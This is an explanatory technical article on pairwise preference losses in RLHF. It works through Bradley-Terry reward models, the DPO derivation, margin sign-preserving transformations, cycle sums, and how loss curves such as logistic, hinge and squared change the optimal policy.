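# When different pairwise preference losses in RLHF optimise the same ranking objective

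## Preference pairs, scores and margins

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Each judgement gives a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x and two responses, one labelled preferred (y+) and the other dispreferred (y−). A preference loss is a formula that turns such pairs into a quantity for training to reduce. Researchers have published dozens of these formulas. Most give each response a score and subtract the dispreferred response's score from the preferred one's. This difference is the margin, Δ, and the penalty for a pair depends on it alone. A positive margin means that the scores put the two responses in the same order as the annotator did.

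Because pairwise losses depend so much on the margin, two losses can favour exactly the same ranking of responses even if their formulas look different, or different rankings even if their formulas look similar.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of a pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, but cautioned that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The preference pair records this choice, but not the reason for it or how strong the preference was.

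### The RLHF pipeline

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to deep neural networks, though not yet to text. People watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the better clip. A neural network learned a reward function that fitted their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to maximise that reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The method uses a reward model because a person cannot judge every attempt.

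Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained language model on demonstrations written by people, then train a reward model, and then apply reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the best-known example. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 preference pairs, so each prompt supplied between 6 and 36 pairs. OpenAI then trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a single score, r(x, y). The labels were noisy, since two contractors who labelled the training data agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

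In the reinforcement learning stage the language model goes by the name of policy, because it is a rule for acting: π(y | x) is the probability with which it produces response y to prompt x. Training raises the average reward of the policy's responses. Left to itself, this process tends to find responses that the reward model overrates, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref, which is normally the fine-tuned model from which this stage began:

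maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average under π of the log-ratio, log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The coefficient β sets how strongly the penalty keeps π close to π_ref.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the reward-model loss

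To get from choices to rewards one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Under it, the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp r(x, y₁) leaves 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))). This is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. The expression depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Christiano and colleagues compare this with chess ratings, where the difference in Elo points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other.

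The loss follows by maximum likelihood, that is, by choosing the reward function under which the observed labels are most probable. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)) over all its pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a change of sign turns maximising into minimising. The penalty for one pair is then

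−log σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−))

and the reward-model loss is the average of this penalty over the dataset. Suppose a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.3 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The margin is 0.8, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.690, and the loss is −log 0.690 ≈ 0.371. Had the annotator picked the other answer, the margin would be −0.8 and the loss about 1.171. A model with no opinion, at margin zero, pays log 2 ≈ 0.693.

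Now add 5 to both rewards. They become 6.3 and 5.5, the margin is still 0.8, and the loss does not move. The same holds for any quantity f(x) that depends on the prompt alone, since

(r(x, y+) + f(x)) − (r(x, y−) + f(x)) = r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)

So comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot identify f. A reward of 6 on one prompt and 2 on another is not evidence that the first prompt got the better answer. Developers fix the level by convention. OpenAI, for example, shifted InstructGPT's rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this choice does not affect the second stage either, because two rewards that differ only by some f(x) have the same optimal policy under the KL penalty.

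Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) used the same loss to order search results in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, before it was applied to language models. Their system, RankNet, is a neural network that scores documents one at a time and learns from pairs of documents returned for the same query. They tested it on 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine. For two documents whose scores differ by o, and a target probability P that the first should rank higher, the loss is −P·o + log(1 + exp(o)). When P = 1, this becomes log(1 + exp(−o)), or −log σ(o). With prompts in place of queries and responses in place of documents, this is the reward-model loss that InstructGPT used seventeen years later. Burges and colleagues also noted that adding the same constant to both scores leaves the ranking unchanged.

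Because each item is scored individually, the margin of A over C is the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C. If people choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, a model that fits both figures must predict that they choose A over C about 69% of the time. If they actually split evenly between A and C, no assignment of scores reproduces all three percentages.

### Direct preference optimisation

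Running the full pipeline is laborious because it involves training a separate reward model and then sampling from the policy throughout reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train the policy directly on the preference pairs, which they called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The derivation has three steps.

The first is to solve the KL-penalised objective exactly. For a single prompt, the policy should maximise the average under π of

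r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation of the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β. The reward term can move inside the logarithm, which gives the average of

log( π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) )

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one over the possible responses. Let Z(x), the partition function, be whatever it does sum to, and define

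π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective is then to minimise KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical. The optimal policy is therefore π_r, which is the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β). If the reference policy chooses equally between two responses with rewards 1 and 0, the optimal policy gives the better one a probability of 0.73 at β = 1 and more than 0.9999 at β = 0.1.

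This formula is of little direct use, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. The next step is to read it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

so that any reward function can be written in terms of the policy that is optimal for it.

What remains is to put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, where only the difference of two rewards matters. The intractable term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. It is an f(x) like any other, and it cancels. Replacing π_r by the policy in training, π_θ, leaves a loss with no reward model in it:

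−log σ( β log(π_θ(y+ | x) / π_ref(y+ | x)) − β log(π_θ(y− | x) / π_ref(y− | x)) )

averaged over the dataset. The log-ratio times β has taken the place of the reward, and Rafailov and colleagues accordingly call it an implicit reward. One might worry that rewards of this particular form are a narrow class. They prove otherwise: if the reference policy gives every response some positive probability, then among all the rewards that differ from a given one only by an f(x), exactly one has the form β log(π/π_ref). The substitution therefore excludes no ranking and no set of Bradley-Terry probabilities, although whether DPO ends at the same policy as the full pipeline depends on further conditions on the data and the model.

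Computing the loss for a pair takes four log-probabilities. The following are invented for the South African example:

| | log π_θ | log π_ref | log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| y+ (Ramaphosa, with caution) | −42 | −45 | 3 |
| y− (Zuma) | −13 | −11 | −2 |

With β = 0.1, the default in the original experiments, the implicit rewards are 0.3 and −0.2, so the margin is 0.5 and the loss is −log σ(0.5) ≈ 0.474. With β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the margin is 2.5 and the loss is about 0.079. At the start of training, π_θ equals π_ref and every log-ratio is zero, so the loss on every pair is log 2.

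Whether the policy in this example ranks the pair correctly depends on the choice of score. The policy is still much more likely to produce the short wrong answer than the long right one, with log-probabilities of −13 and −42 respectively. Scored by plain log-probability, the pair has a margin of −29, so the policy ranks it wrongly. Scored by log-ratio, the policy ranks it correctly, because training has made the wrong answer's lead in log-probability smaller than it was under the reference policy.

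### The general form

RankNet's loss, the reward-model loss and the DPO loss are all instances of one expression:

E[ ℓ( s(x, y+) − s(x, y−) ) ]

A method gives each response a score s, and the loss curve ℓ turns a margin Δ into a penalty. RankNet, reward models and DPO all use the logistic curve ℓ(Δ) = −log σ(Δ). The score is a network's output in RankNet and reward models, and β times the log-ratio in DPO.

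The separation comes from *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which treats learning from preferences as binary classification. The sign of the margin is the prediction, and the annotator's choice is the correct answer. Ideally, training would minimise the share of pairs with the wrong sign, but the error on each pair jumps between zero and one, which leaves no useful gradient. Training minimises a convex function of the margin instead. The framework covers the logistic and other convex functions, such as the hinge of SLiC and the square of IPO, provided that the function slopes downwards at a margin of zero, so that the penalty pushes the margin towards the positive side. The form does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model, only on the weaker assumption that each response has one score. A more general predictor could take in both responses together, and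 its outputs for A over B and B over C would not need to add up to its output for A over C.

The logistic curve has been modified since the method was first used. Christiano and colleagues assumed that their annotators answered at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. They therefore used 0.05 + 0.9σ(Δ) as the predicted probability instead of σ(Δ). This limits the penalty for a badly misranked pair to about 3, whereas the plain logistic penalty grows without limit.

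DPO has had many successors. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO among them, each meant to fix some shortcoming of earlier methods, and complain that having so many methods has left practitioners without clear guidance on which to use. By then the variants already had their own overviews, such as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). It is often hard to tell from a method's formula whether its objective is new or an old one in different notation.

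The number of reward-model losses has grown similarly. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects several adjustments for datasets in which annotators also grade how much better the preferred response is. The developers of Llama 2 tried subtracting a target margin inside the logistic function, ranging from 3 for "significantly better" to 0 for "negligibly better". For HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, researchers multiplied each pair's whole loss by a weight of up to 3. Afsharrad and colleagues object that neither adjustment includes a model of how annotators assign grades, which leaves the numbers to intuition. The margin or weight also depends on the annotator's grade for each pair, so the general form's single fixed curve ℓ can no longer describe the loss on every pair.

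## What "the same objective" can mean, and which changes keep the sign of a margin

Target margins like Llama 2's and loss weights like HelpSteer2's change the formula of a loss. Whether they also change the objective depends on how we define "the same objective", which we can reasonably do in at least four ways.

### Four relations between objectives

Two objectives have an identical loss if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, with the same multiple and constant for every policy. For example, taking logarithms to base 2 multiplies the logistic loss by 1.44, and subtracting log 2 makes DPO's loss zero at the start of training. Neither change moves the minimum or alters the gradient's direction.

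Two objectives have the same margin if, for every policy, they assign the same Δ to every preference pair. They have the same order if, for every policy, their margins have the same sign on every pair, with zero counted as a separate sign. One can check both relations at a fixed policy, without training.

Two losses have the same optimum if training would end at the same policy for both. This policy is their population minimiser, meaning that its scores minimise each loss given the true preference probabilities and no sampling error.

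A prompt with two responses, a and b, is enough to distinguish these relations. Suppose annotators prefer a to b 75% of the time and the reference policy produces a with probability 0.25. Let p be the probability of a under the policy in training. If the score is plain log-probability, the margin of a over b is log(p/(1 − p)). If the score is the log-ratio, the margin is larger by log 3, because the reference policy makes b three times as likely as a.

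The expected logistic loss is −0.75 log σ(Δ) − 0.25 log σ(−Δ). It is lowest where σ(Δ) = 0.75, which means Δ = log 3 ≈ 1.10. The squared loss (Δ − 1)² has the expected value 0.75(Δ − 1)² + 0.25(−Δ − 1)², which is lowest at Δ = 0.5. Solving for p gives the last column of this table:

| Loss curve | Score | Margin of a over b at p = 0.4 | Best p |
|---|---|---|---|
| logistic | log-probability | −0.41 | 0.75 |
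| logistic | log-ratio × 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| logistic | log-ratio × 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| squared | log-ratio × 1 | 0.69 | 0.35 |

Plain log-probability and DPO with β = 0.5 have the same optimum here, but their margins have opposite signs at p = 0.4. The optima match only because of these particular numbers. If the reference probability of a were 0.3, DPO's best p would be 0.79. DPO with β = 0.5 and DPO with β = 1 have the same order, since the margin with β = 1 is always twice the margin with β = 0.5, but their optima differ. With β = 1, the logistic and squared losses have the same margin on every pair but lead to different policies.

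Identical losses have the same optimum, and losses with the same margin give the same order. These are the only two implications that hold without further conditions. Two losses are identical if they use the same margin and the same loss curve, and average over the same pairs with the same weights.

Two papers can use an identical loss and still order a pair differently, because they define the margin differently. For the loss −log σ(Δ − 1), one paper may call Δ − 1 the margin and keep the ordinary logistic curve, while another calls Δ the margin and shifts the curve by 1. Where Δ = 0.5, the first reports a margin of −0.5 and the second reports 0.5. Comparing signs therefore makes sense only after splitting both formulas into margin and loss curve in the same way.

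### Changes that keep every sign

Write Δ for the original margin and Δ′ for the margin after a change.

If we add a quantity f(x) that depends only on the prompt to every score, it cancels when we subtract one response's score from another's, as it did for rewards. The two objectives therefore have the same margin as well as the same order.

Multiplying a margin Δ by a positive pair weight w gives Δ′ = wΔ, which has the same sign as Δ. This holds for each pair separately, so w may differ between pairs and may even depend on the policy. It must not be zero, because Δ′ would then be zero whatever the sign of Δ. HelpSteer2's weights multiply the loss rather than the margin, so they do not change Δ.

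Conversely, if two objectives have the same order, then the ratio Δ′/Δ is positive on every pair with a non-zero margin, and we can call that ratio a pair weight. So two objectives have the same order exactly when their margins differ only by positive pair weights. This is a weak relation, because multiplying one margin by 1,000 and all the others by 0.001 keeps the order the same.

An increasing function g of the margin Δ keeps every sign if g(0) = 0. If Δ > 0, then g(Δ) > g(0) = 0, and if Δ < 0, then g(Δ) < g(0) = 0. Examples are Δ³ and 2σ(Δ) − 1, the second of which squeezes all margins into the range from −1 to 1.

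The function can also act on the scores before the subtraction. If h is increasing, h(s(y+)) is greater than h(s(y−)) exactly when s(y+) is greater than s(y−), so h(s(y+)) − h(s(y−)) has the same sign as Δ. This is why scoring responses by probability or by log-probability gives the same ranking. The function h needs no condition at zero and can vary from prompt to prompt, as long as it is the same for both responses to a prompt. The sizes of the margins can change a great deal. With h(s) = exp(s), scores of 1 and 0 have a new margin of 1.72, while scores of 3 and 2 have one of 12.70, although both original margins are 1.

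Applying an increasing function to the whole score keeps the sign of a margin, but applying it to parts of the score before adding them can change the sign. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give an example with one reward for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Response A beats a reference answer with probability 0.9 on both properties. Response B beats it with probability 0.45 on one property and 0.99 on the other. Bradley-Terry rewards are log-odds, and relative to the reference answer they add up to 4.39 for each response, so the two tie. Converting each log-odds to a log-probability is an increasing transformation, but if it is done before adding, the totals are −0.21 for A and −0.81 for B, which favours A. If the 0.99 were 0.991, the raw sum would favour B and the transformed sum would still favour A.

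### Changes that can reverse a sign

Adding a term c(y) that depends on the response changes the margin by c(y+) − c(y−). The sign flips whenever this difference has the opposite sign to Δ and is larger in absolute value. Switching from log-probability to log-ratio adds such a term, so introducing a reference policy can change the order of two responses. In the South African example, this switch moved the margin from −29 to 5.

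Dividing each response's log-probability by its length can change the sign of a margin. Suppose a policy gives a 10-token response a log-probability of −20 and a 16-token response −24. In total, the shorter response is ahead by 4, so the policy is about 55 times as likely to produce it. Per token, the scores are −2.0 and −1.5, so the longer response is ahead by 0.5. The rule about positive factors does not apply here because a pair weight multiplies the difference between two scores, whereas this division multiplies one score by 1/10 and the other by 1/16. When both responses have the same length, both scores are multiplied by the same factor and the sign stays the same.

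Suppose two responses have log-probabilities −A and −B and lengths m and n. The total favours the first response when A/B < 1, and the per-token score favours it when A/B < m/n, so the two scores give opposite rankings exactly when A/B lies strictly between 1 and m/n. In the example, A/B is 0.83 and m/n is 0.625, so the rankings are opposite. If the longer response had contained 12 tokens, the per-token scores would have tied at −2.0.

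Subtracting a constant γ from the margin Δ leaves the scores unchanged but makes the shifted margin negative whenever Δ is between 0 and γ. With γ = 1, a correctly ranked pair with Δ = 0.5 has a shifted margin of −0.5. If the annotator had preferred the other response, Δ would be −0.5 and the shifted margin −1.5, so the shifted margin is negative whichever response the annotator prefers. Its sign shows whether the policy has reached the target margin, but not which response the policy ranks higher.

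The same problem arises for any increasing function g of the margin with g(0) ≠ 0. *OPAL* (Gaikwad, 2025), which proposes comparing preference objectives by formal rules, includes a lemma that any strictly monotone function of the margin either preserves all signs or flips all of them. The function g(t) = t + 1 is a counterexample. It turns a margin of −0.5 into 0.5 and a margin of 0.5 into 1.5, so only the first changes sign. The lemma holds if we add the condition g(0) = 0.

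Someone who knows g can still recover the order by comparing g(Δ) with g(0) instead of zero. People do this when they compare a Bradley-Terry probability with σ(0) = 1/2. A predicted probability of 0.4 is positive but corresponds to a negative margin.

### The cycle sum

Signs are one thing to check about a set of margins. Another is whether they are differences of scores at all. For three responses a, b and c to the same prompt, the cycle sum is

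Δ(a,b) + Δ(b,c) + Δ(c,a)

If Δ(a,b) = s(a) − s(b), and likewise for the other two margins, then each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum is zero. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, call this sum the curl, after its counterpart in vector calculus, and compare it to currency exchange. If the margins are logarithms of exchange rates, a sum of zero means that a trader who converts dollars to euros to yen and back neither gains nor loses money.

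The converse holds if every pair has a margin and swapping the two responses changes only its sign. Pick any response o and define s(y) = Δ(y,o). A zero cycle sum for a, b and o gives Δ(a,b) = −Δ(b,o) − Δ(o,a) = Δ(a,o) − Δ(b,o) = s(a) − s(b). When some pairs lack a margin, checking triangles is not enough. Jiang and colleagues give an example with six items that has a zero cycle sum on every triangle but is inconsistent around a loop through all six. Preference datasets lack many comparisons, but these gaps matter little when the question is about a loss, because a method's margins for any three responses can be computed from its formula without labels.

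Multiplying margins by positive weights that depend on the pair keeps their signs, but can stop the margins around a cycle from adding up to zero. If responses a, b and c have scores 2, 1 and 0, the margins around the cycle are 1, 1 and −2, which add up to zero. Multiplying the margin between a and b by 3 changes the sum to 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. The signs and the ranking stay the same, but no assignment of scores produces these margins. This makes the three responses a witness, a concrete numerical example that proves an objective cannot take a given form. A weight that depends only on the prompt multiplies all three margins equally, so the sum stays at zero.

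A non-zero cycle sum therefore does not prove that preferences form a cycle. Jiang and colleagues point this out for margins that record only which item won, as +1 or −1. For three items, the sum is 1 or −1 when the ranking is perfectly consistent, and 3 or −3 only when a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, or the reverse.

A nonzero cycle sum matters when we fit scores to the margins. Jiang and colleagues do this by least squares, choosing the scores whose differences come closest to the given margins. Suppose the weight on the pair (a,b) is 10, so that the margins for (a,b), (b,c) and (c,a) are 10, 1 and −2, which sum to 9. For three items, the best fit subtracts a third of that sum from each margin, leaving 7, −2 and −5. The fitted scores put c ahead of b, although the margin between b and c was positive and its weight had not changed. So a pair weight that preserves every sign at a fixed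 policy can still reverse a pair in the scores fitted to the weighted margins.

Subtracting a constant γ from each margin makes the cycle sum (Δ(a,b) − γ) + (Δ(b,c) − γ) + (Δ(c,a) − γ) = −3γ. For scores 2, 1 and 0 and γ = 0.5, this is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2.5 = −1.5. Reversing the cycle also gives −3γ, whereas a true curl would change sign. The subtraction breaks the assumption that Δ(b,a) = −Δ(a,b), on which the theory of Jiang and colleagues rests. The underlying scores are sound, and moving γ from the margin into the loss function makes the sum zero again.

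The two checks come apart in both directions:

| Change | Keeps every sign? | Keeps the cycle sum at zero? |
|---|---|---|
| prompt-only constant added to scores | yes | yes |
| increasing function of the score | yes | yes |
| positive weight that differs between pairs | yes | not in general |
| increasing g of the margin, g(0) = 0 | yes | not in general (Δ³ turns 1, 1, −2 into 1, 1, −8) |
| response-dependent term added to scores | not in general | yes |
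| score divided by response length | not in general | yes |
| constant γ subtracted from the margin | not in general | no, it becomes −3γ |

Length division passes the cycle test because a per-token log-probability is still one number per response. Passing the test shows that some score exists, but not that another method uses the same score.

### The same ranking with a different optimal policy

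A reward model used only for ranking can be any increasing transformation of the true reward. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) build on this in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* by requiring that a learned reward r̂ and the true reward r satisfy (r̂₁ − r̂₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0 for any two prompt-response pairs, which means that r̂ is a strictly increasing function of r. This is stricter than preserving the order within each prompt, because it also covers responses to different prompts. If a response to one prompt has a true reward of 2 and a response to another has a true reward of 1, adding 5 to every reward on the second prompt changes no ranking within a prompt, but the second response now scores 6 and ranks above the first.

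Nobody observes the true reward, so Sun and colleagues define order consistency as the probability that the model orders a pair the same way as the annotator. They prove that a model with high order consistency also orders most pairs correctly by true reward, if annotators are more reliable on pairs with a wide reward gap. But for every error level the theorem allows, its final bound assumes that annotators pick the truly better response more than 90% of the time on nearly all pairs. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which would correspond to about 84% accuracy if they made independent mistakes at the same rate on every pair.

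A Bradley-Terry model is then only one way of learning an order. Sun and colleagues propose another, which trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison and uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward. They justify this by claiming that a monotonic transformation "won't affect optimization results". The claim is correct for best-of-n sampling but not for the KL-penalised objective of standard RLHF. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, so only the order of the rewards matters.

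Under the optimal policy for that objective, Z(x) cancels from the odds between two responses, which are

π(y₁ | x) / π(y₂ | x) = (π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)) · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β)

The optimal policy depends directly on the size of the reward gap. Wang and colleagues work through a case with β = 1 and two good responses, which beat a reference answer with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. Their Bradley-Terry rewards differ by 2.31, so the optimal policy multiplies the odds in favour of the slightly better response by about 10. If the reward is instead the log-probability of beating the reference answer, the ranking is the same, but the gap is only 0.009 and the odds are multiplied by 1.01. Starting from even odds, the better response ends up with a probability of 91% under the Bradley-Terry reward and 50.2% under the log-probability reward.

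The formula also implies that, for a fixed β and a reference policy that gives every response nonzero probability, the optimal policy determines the reward difference between any two responses to the same prompt. Two reward functions therefore have the same optimal policy exactly when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Any other increasing transformation of the reward preserves the ranking but changes the optimal policy.

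Even adding the prompt-only constant is harmless only if the reward is not then transformed non-linearly. Rewards of 1.3 and 0.5 fit preference data as well as rewards of 6.3 and 5.5, but after applying log σ, the gap is 0.233 for the first pair and 0.002 for the second. The transformed objective would therefore depend on whatever offset training happened to produce. Wang and colleagues avoid this by first subtracting the reward of a reference response to the same prompt.

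They tested the method on a small PaLM 2 model, with rewards learned from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. At every KL divergence from the starting policy, policies trained on the centred and transformed reward won more comparisons than those trained on the raw reward, as judged by both a larger PaLM 2 model and a separate reward model. The raw-reward policies also relied more on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. On the helpfulness task, Wang and colleagues also tried each step alone. Subtracting the reference reward made no difference, as the formula predicts for a constant that depends only on the prompt, and applying log σ without the subtraction did worse than using the raw reward. These results come from one small policy model, but the rewards compared all rank the responses to any given prompt identically.

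In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study more generally what preference data can determine. They ask which changes to a reward leave the data unchanged, and which leave the resulting policy unchanged. A data source is good enough for a purpose if any two rewards it cannot distinguish lead to the same result. They study agents that act over many steps, and one of their data sources is human comparisons of stretches of behaviour.

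Noiseless comparisons reveal only an order. They determine the reward up to some increasing transformations, which must map zero to zero because the comparisons include trajectory segments of different lengths. Comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise also reveal the size of reward differences. If people prefer one response 73% of the time, the rewards differ by 1, and if they prefer it 88% of the time, the rewards differ by 2. If they always prefer it, the difference could be any size. Skalse and colleagues stress that recovering these differences depends on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise.

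Even without a KL penalty, the order of the rewards may not determine the optimal policy. Suppose three outcomes have rewards 0, 1 and 3. An even gamble between the best and the worst has an average reward of 1.5, which is better than the middle outcome. If the middle reward were 2, the order would be the same but the gamble would be the worse choice. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noiseless comparisons do not determine the optimal policy in environments with chance events. If the objective adds an entropy bonus, which is closely related to a KL penalty, even fewer changes to the reward preserve the optimal policy. Even doubling the reward can alter it, because the policy spreads its probability over several actions and so always depends on how much better one action is than another.

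The disagreement with Sun and colleagues narrows as β falls. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that, for continuous rewards and a particular family of transformations, the KL divergence between the optimal policies under any two of the transformations shrinks in proportion to β as β approaches zero. When β is very small, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the highest-reward responses, and an increasing transformation does not change which responses those are. At the values of β that people train with, the difference between the policies can be large.

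Two objectives can have the same optimum even though they are different functions of the policy. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from tasks with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, where the aim is to get at least one correct answer in k samples (pass@k). The paper proves that the KL-penalised version of this objective has the same optimum as the ordinary single-sample objective with the reward multiplied by k(1 − p\*)^(k−1), where p\* is the optimal policy's success rate on the prompt.

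Because the multiplier is positive, a correct answer always outranks a wrong one, but the multiplier still changes the optimal policy considerably. With k = 4 and β = 0.5, on a prompt that the reference policy solves 27% of the time, the optimal success rate is 73% under the ordinary objective and 50% under pass@4, where the multiplier is 0.5. On a prompt that the reference policy solves 0.033% of the time, the multiplier is 2.9, and the optimal success rate rises from 0.24% to 10%. For continuous rewards, where the aim is a high maximum among k samples, Matrenok and colleagues obtain the corresponding optimum by applying a different increasing function to the reward for each prompt.

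They also extend the idea to DPO by giving each prompt its own β, equal to the usual β divided by the multiplier. For any fixed policy, this only multiplies DPO's margins by positive factors, so their signs stay the same, but it changes which policy minimises the loss.

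## Logistic, hinge and squared losses on the same margin

Losses that share DPO's margin have the same order, but their optima can differ with the loss curve.

Write this margin as Δ = βρ, where ρ is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. In generalised preference optimisation (GPO), Tang and colleagues list six curves for it, three of which had no counterpart in preference training when they wrote:

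| Loss curve | ℓ(Δ) | Method |
|---|---|---|
| logistic | log(1 + exp(−Δ)) | DPO |
| hinge | max(0, 1 − Δ) | SLiC, with a reference policy |
| squared | (Δ − 1)² | IPO |
| exponential | exp(−Δ) | none |
| truncated squared | max(0, 1 − Δ)² | none |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(Δ))² | none |

The whole family of losses is described as convex, but the Savage loss, which comes from work on classifiers that tolerate outliers, is not convex at margins below about −0.69.

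SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) originally applied the hinge loss to plain log-probabilities and added a separate term to keep the policy close to a fine-tuned model. Tianqi Liu and colleagues later put the reference policy inside the margin. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this later version SLiC in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, and the table uses the same name.

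### ΨPO transforms a probability

It is easy to confuse GPO with ΨPO, because DPO and IPO are special cases of both. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced ΨPO and derived IPO from it. The objective is

maximise over π: E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy being trained and y′ from μ, the policy that generated the dataset. An annotator prefers y to y′ with probability p(y ≻ y′), Ψ is any non-decreasing function, and τ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Training changes the margin, which GPO's ℓ acts on, but it cannot change p(y ≻ y′), which Ψ acts on.

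If Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) and the Bradley-Terry model holds, Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) equals r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, so the optimal policy is the one that RLHF and DPO aim for. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) describes Ψ as a function of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model defines. Azar and colleagues define it as a function of the annotators' true preference probability, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model holds.

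Azar and colleagues object that the log-odds give tiny gains near certainty as much weight as large gains near 50%. Raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.9933 increases the log-odds by about as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.60. They propose Ψ(p) = p instead, which makes a response's reward its average probability of being preferred to a response drawn from μ.

The squared loss follows from this choice. Under the optimal policy, the log-ratios of two responses differ by 1/τ times the difference between their average win probabilities. Azar and colleagues penalise the squared deviation from that value. They then prove that one annotator's label, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, can stand in for the unknown difference in win probabilities, which changes the loss only by a constant. Each pair enters the loss in both orders, with a target of 1/τ in one and 0 in the other, and the two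 squares combine into

(ρ − 1/(2τ))²

The substitution works because labels of 1 and 0 average to p. It would fail for the log-odds, which are infinite at 0 and 1.

Published formulas for IPO use two scales. GPO's version sets the target at Δ = 1, which means ρ = 1/β, whereas Azar and colleagues set it at ρ = 1/(2τ). GPO's β is therefore twice their τ, so τ = 0.1 corresponds to β = 0.2.

### The best margin for each pair

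Suppose annotators prefer a to b with probability p, and let Δ be the margin of a over b. The expected loss is

p · ℓ(Δ) + (1 − p) · ℓ(−Δ)

The expected logistic loss has derivative σ(Δ) − p, which is zero at Δ = log(p/(1 − p)). The expected exponential loss reaches its minimum where p·exp(−Δ) = (1 − p)·exp(Δ), which gives half the log-odds, Δ = ½ log(p/(1 − p)). The expected squared loss is Δ² − 2(2p − 1)Δ + 1, which has its minimum at Δ = 2p − 1.

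The expected hinge loss is 1 − (2p − 1)Δ for margins between −1 and 1. If p is above one half, the loss falls as Δ increases to 1. Beyond that point, only the annotators who prefer b contribute, and the loss rises as (1 − p)(1 + Δ). The minimum is therefore at Δ = 1, however small the majority for a.

| Loss curve | Best margin | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistic, Savage | log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.41 | 2.20 | infinite |
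| exponential | ½ log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.20 | 1.10 | infinite |
| squared | 2p − 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| truncated squared | 2p − 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | any margin from 1 upwards |
| hinge | 1 if p > ½ | 1 | 1 | any margin from 1 upwards |

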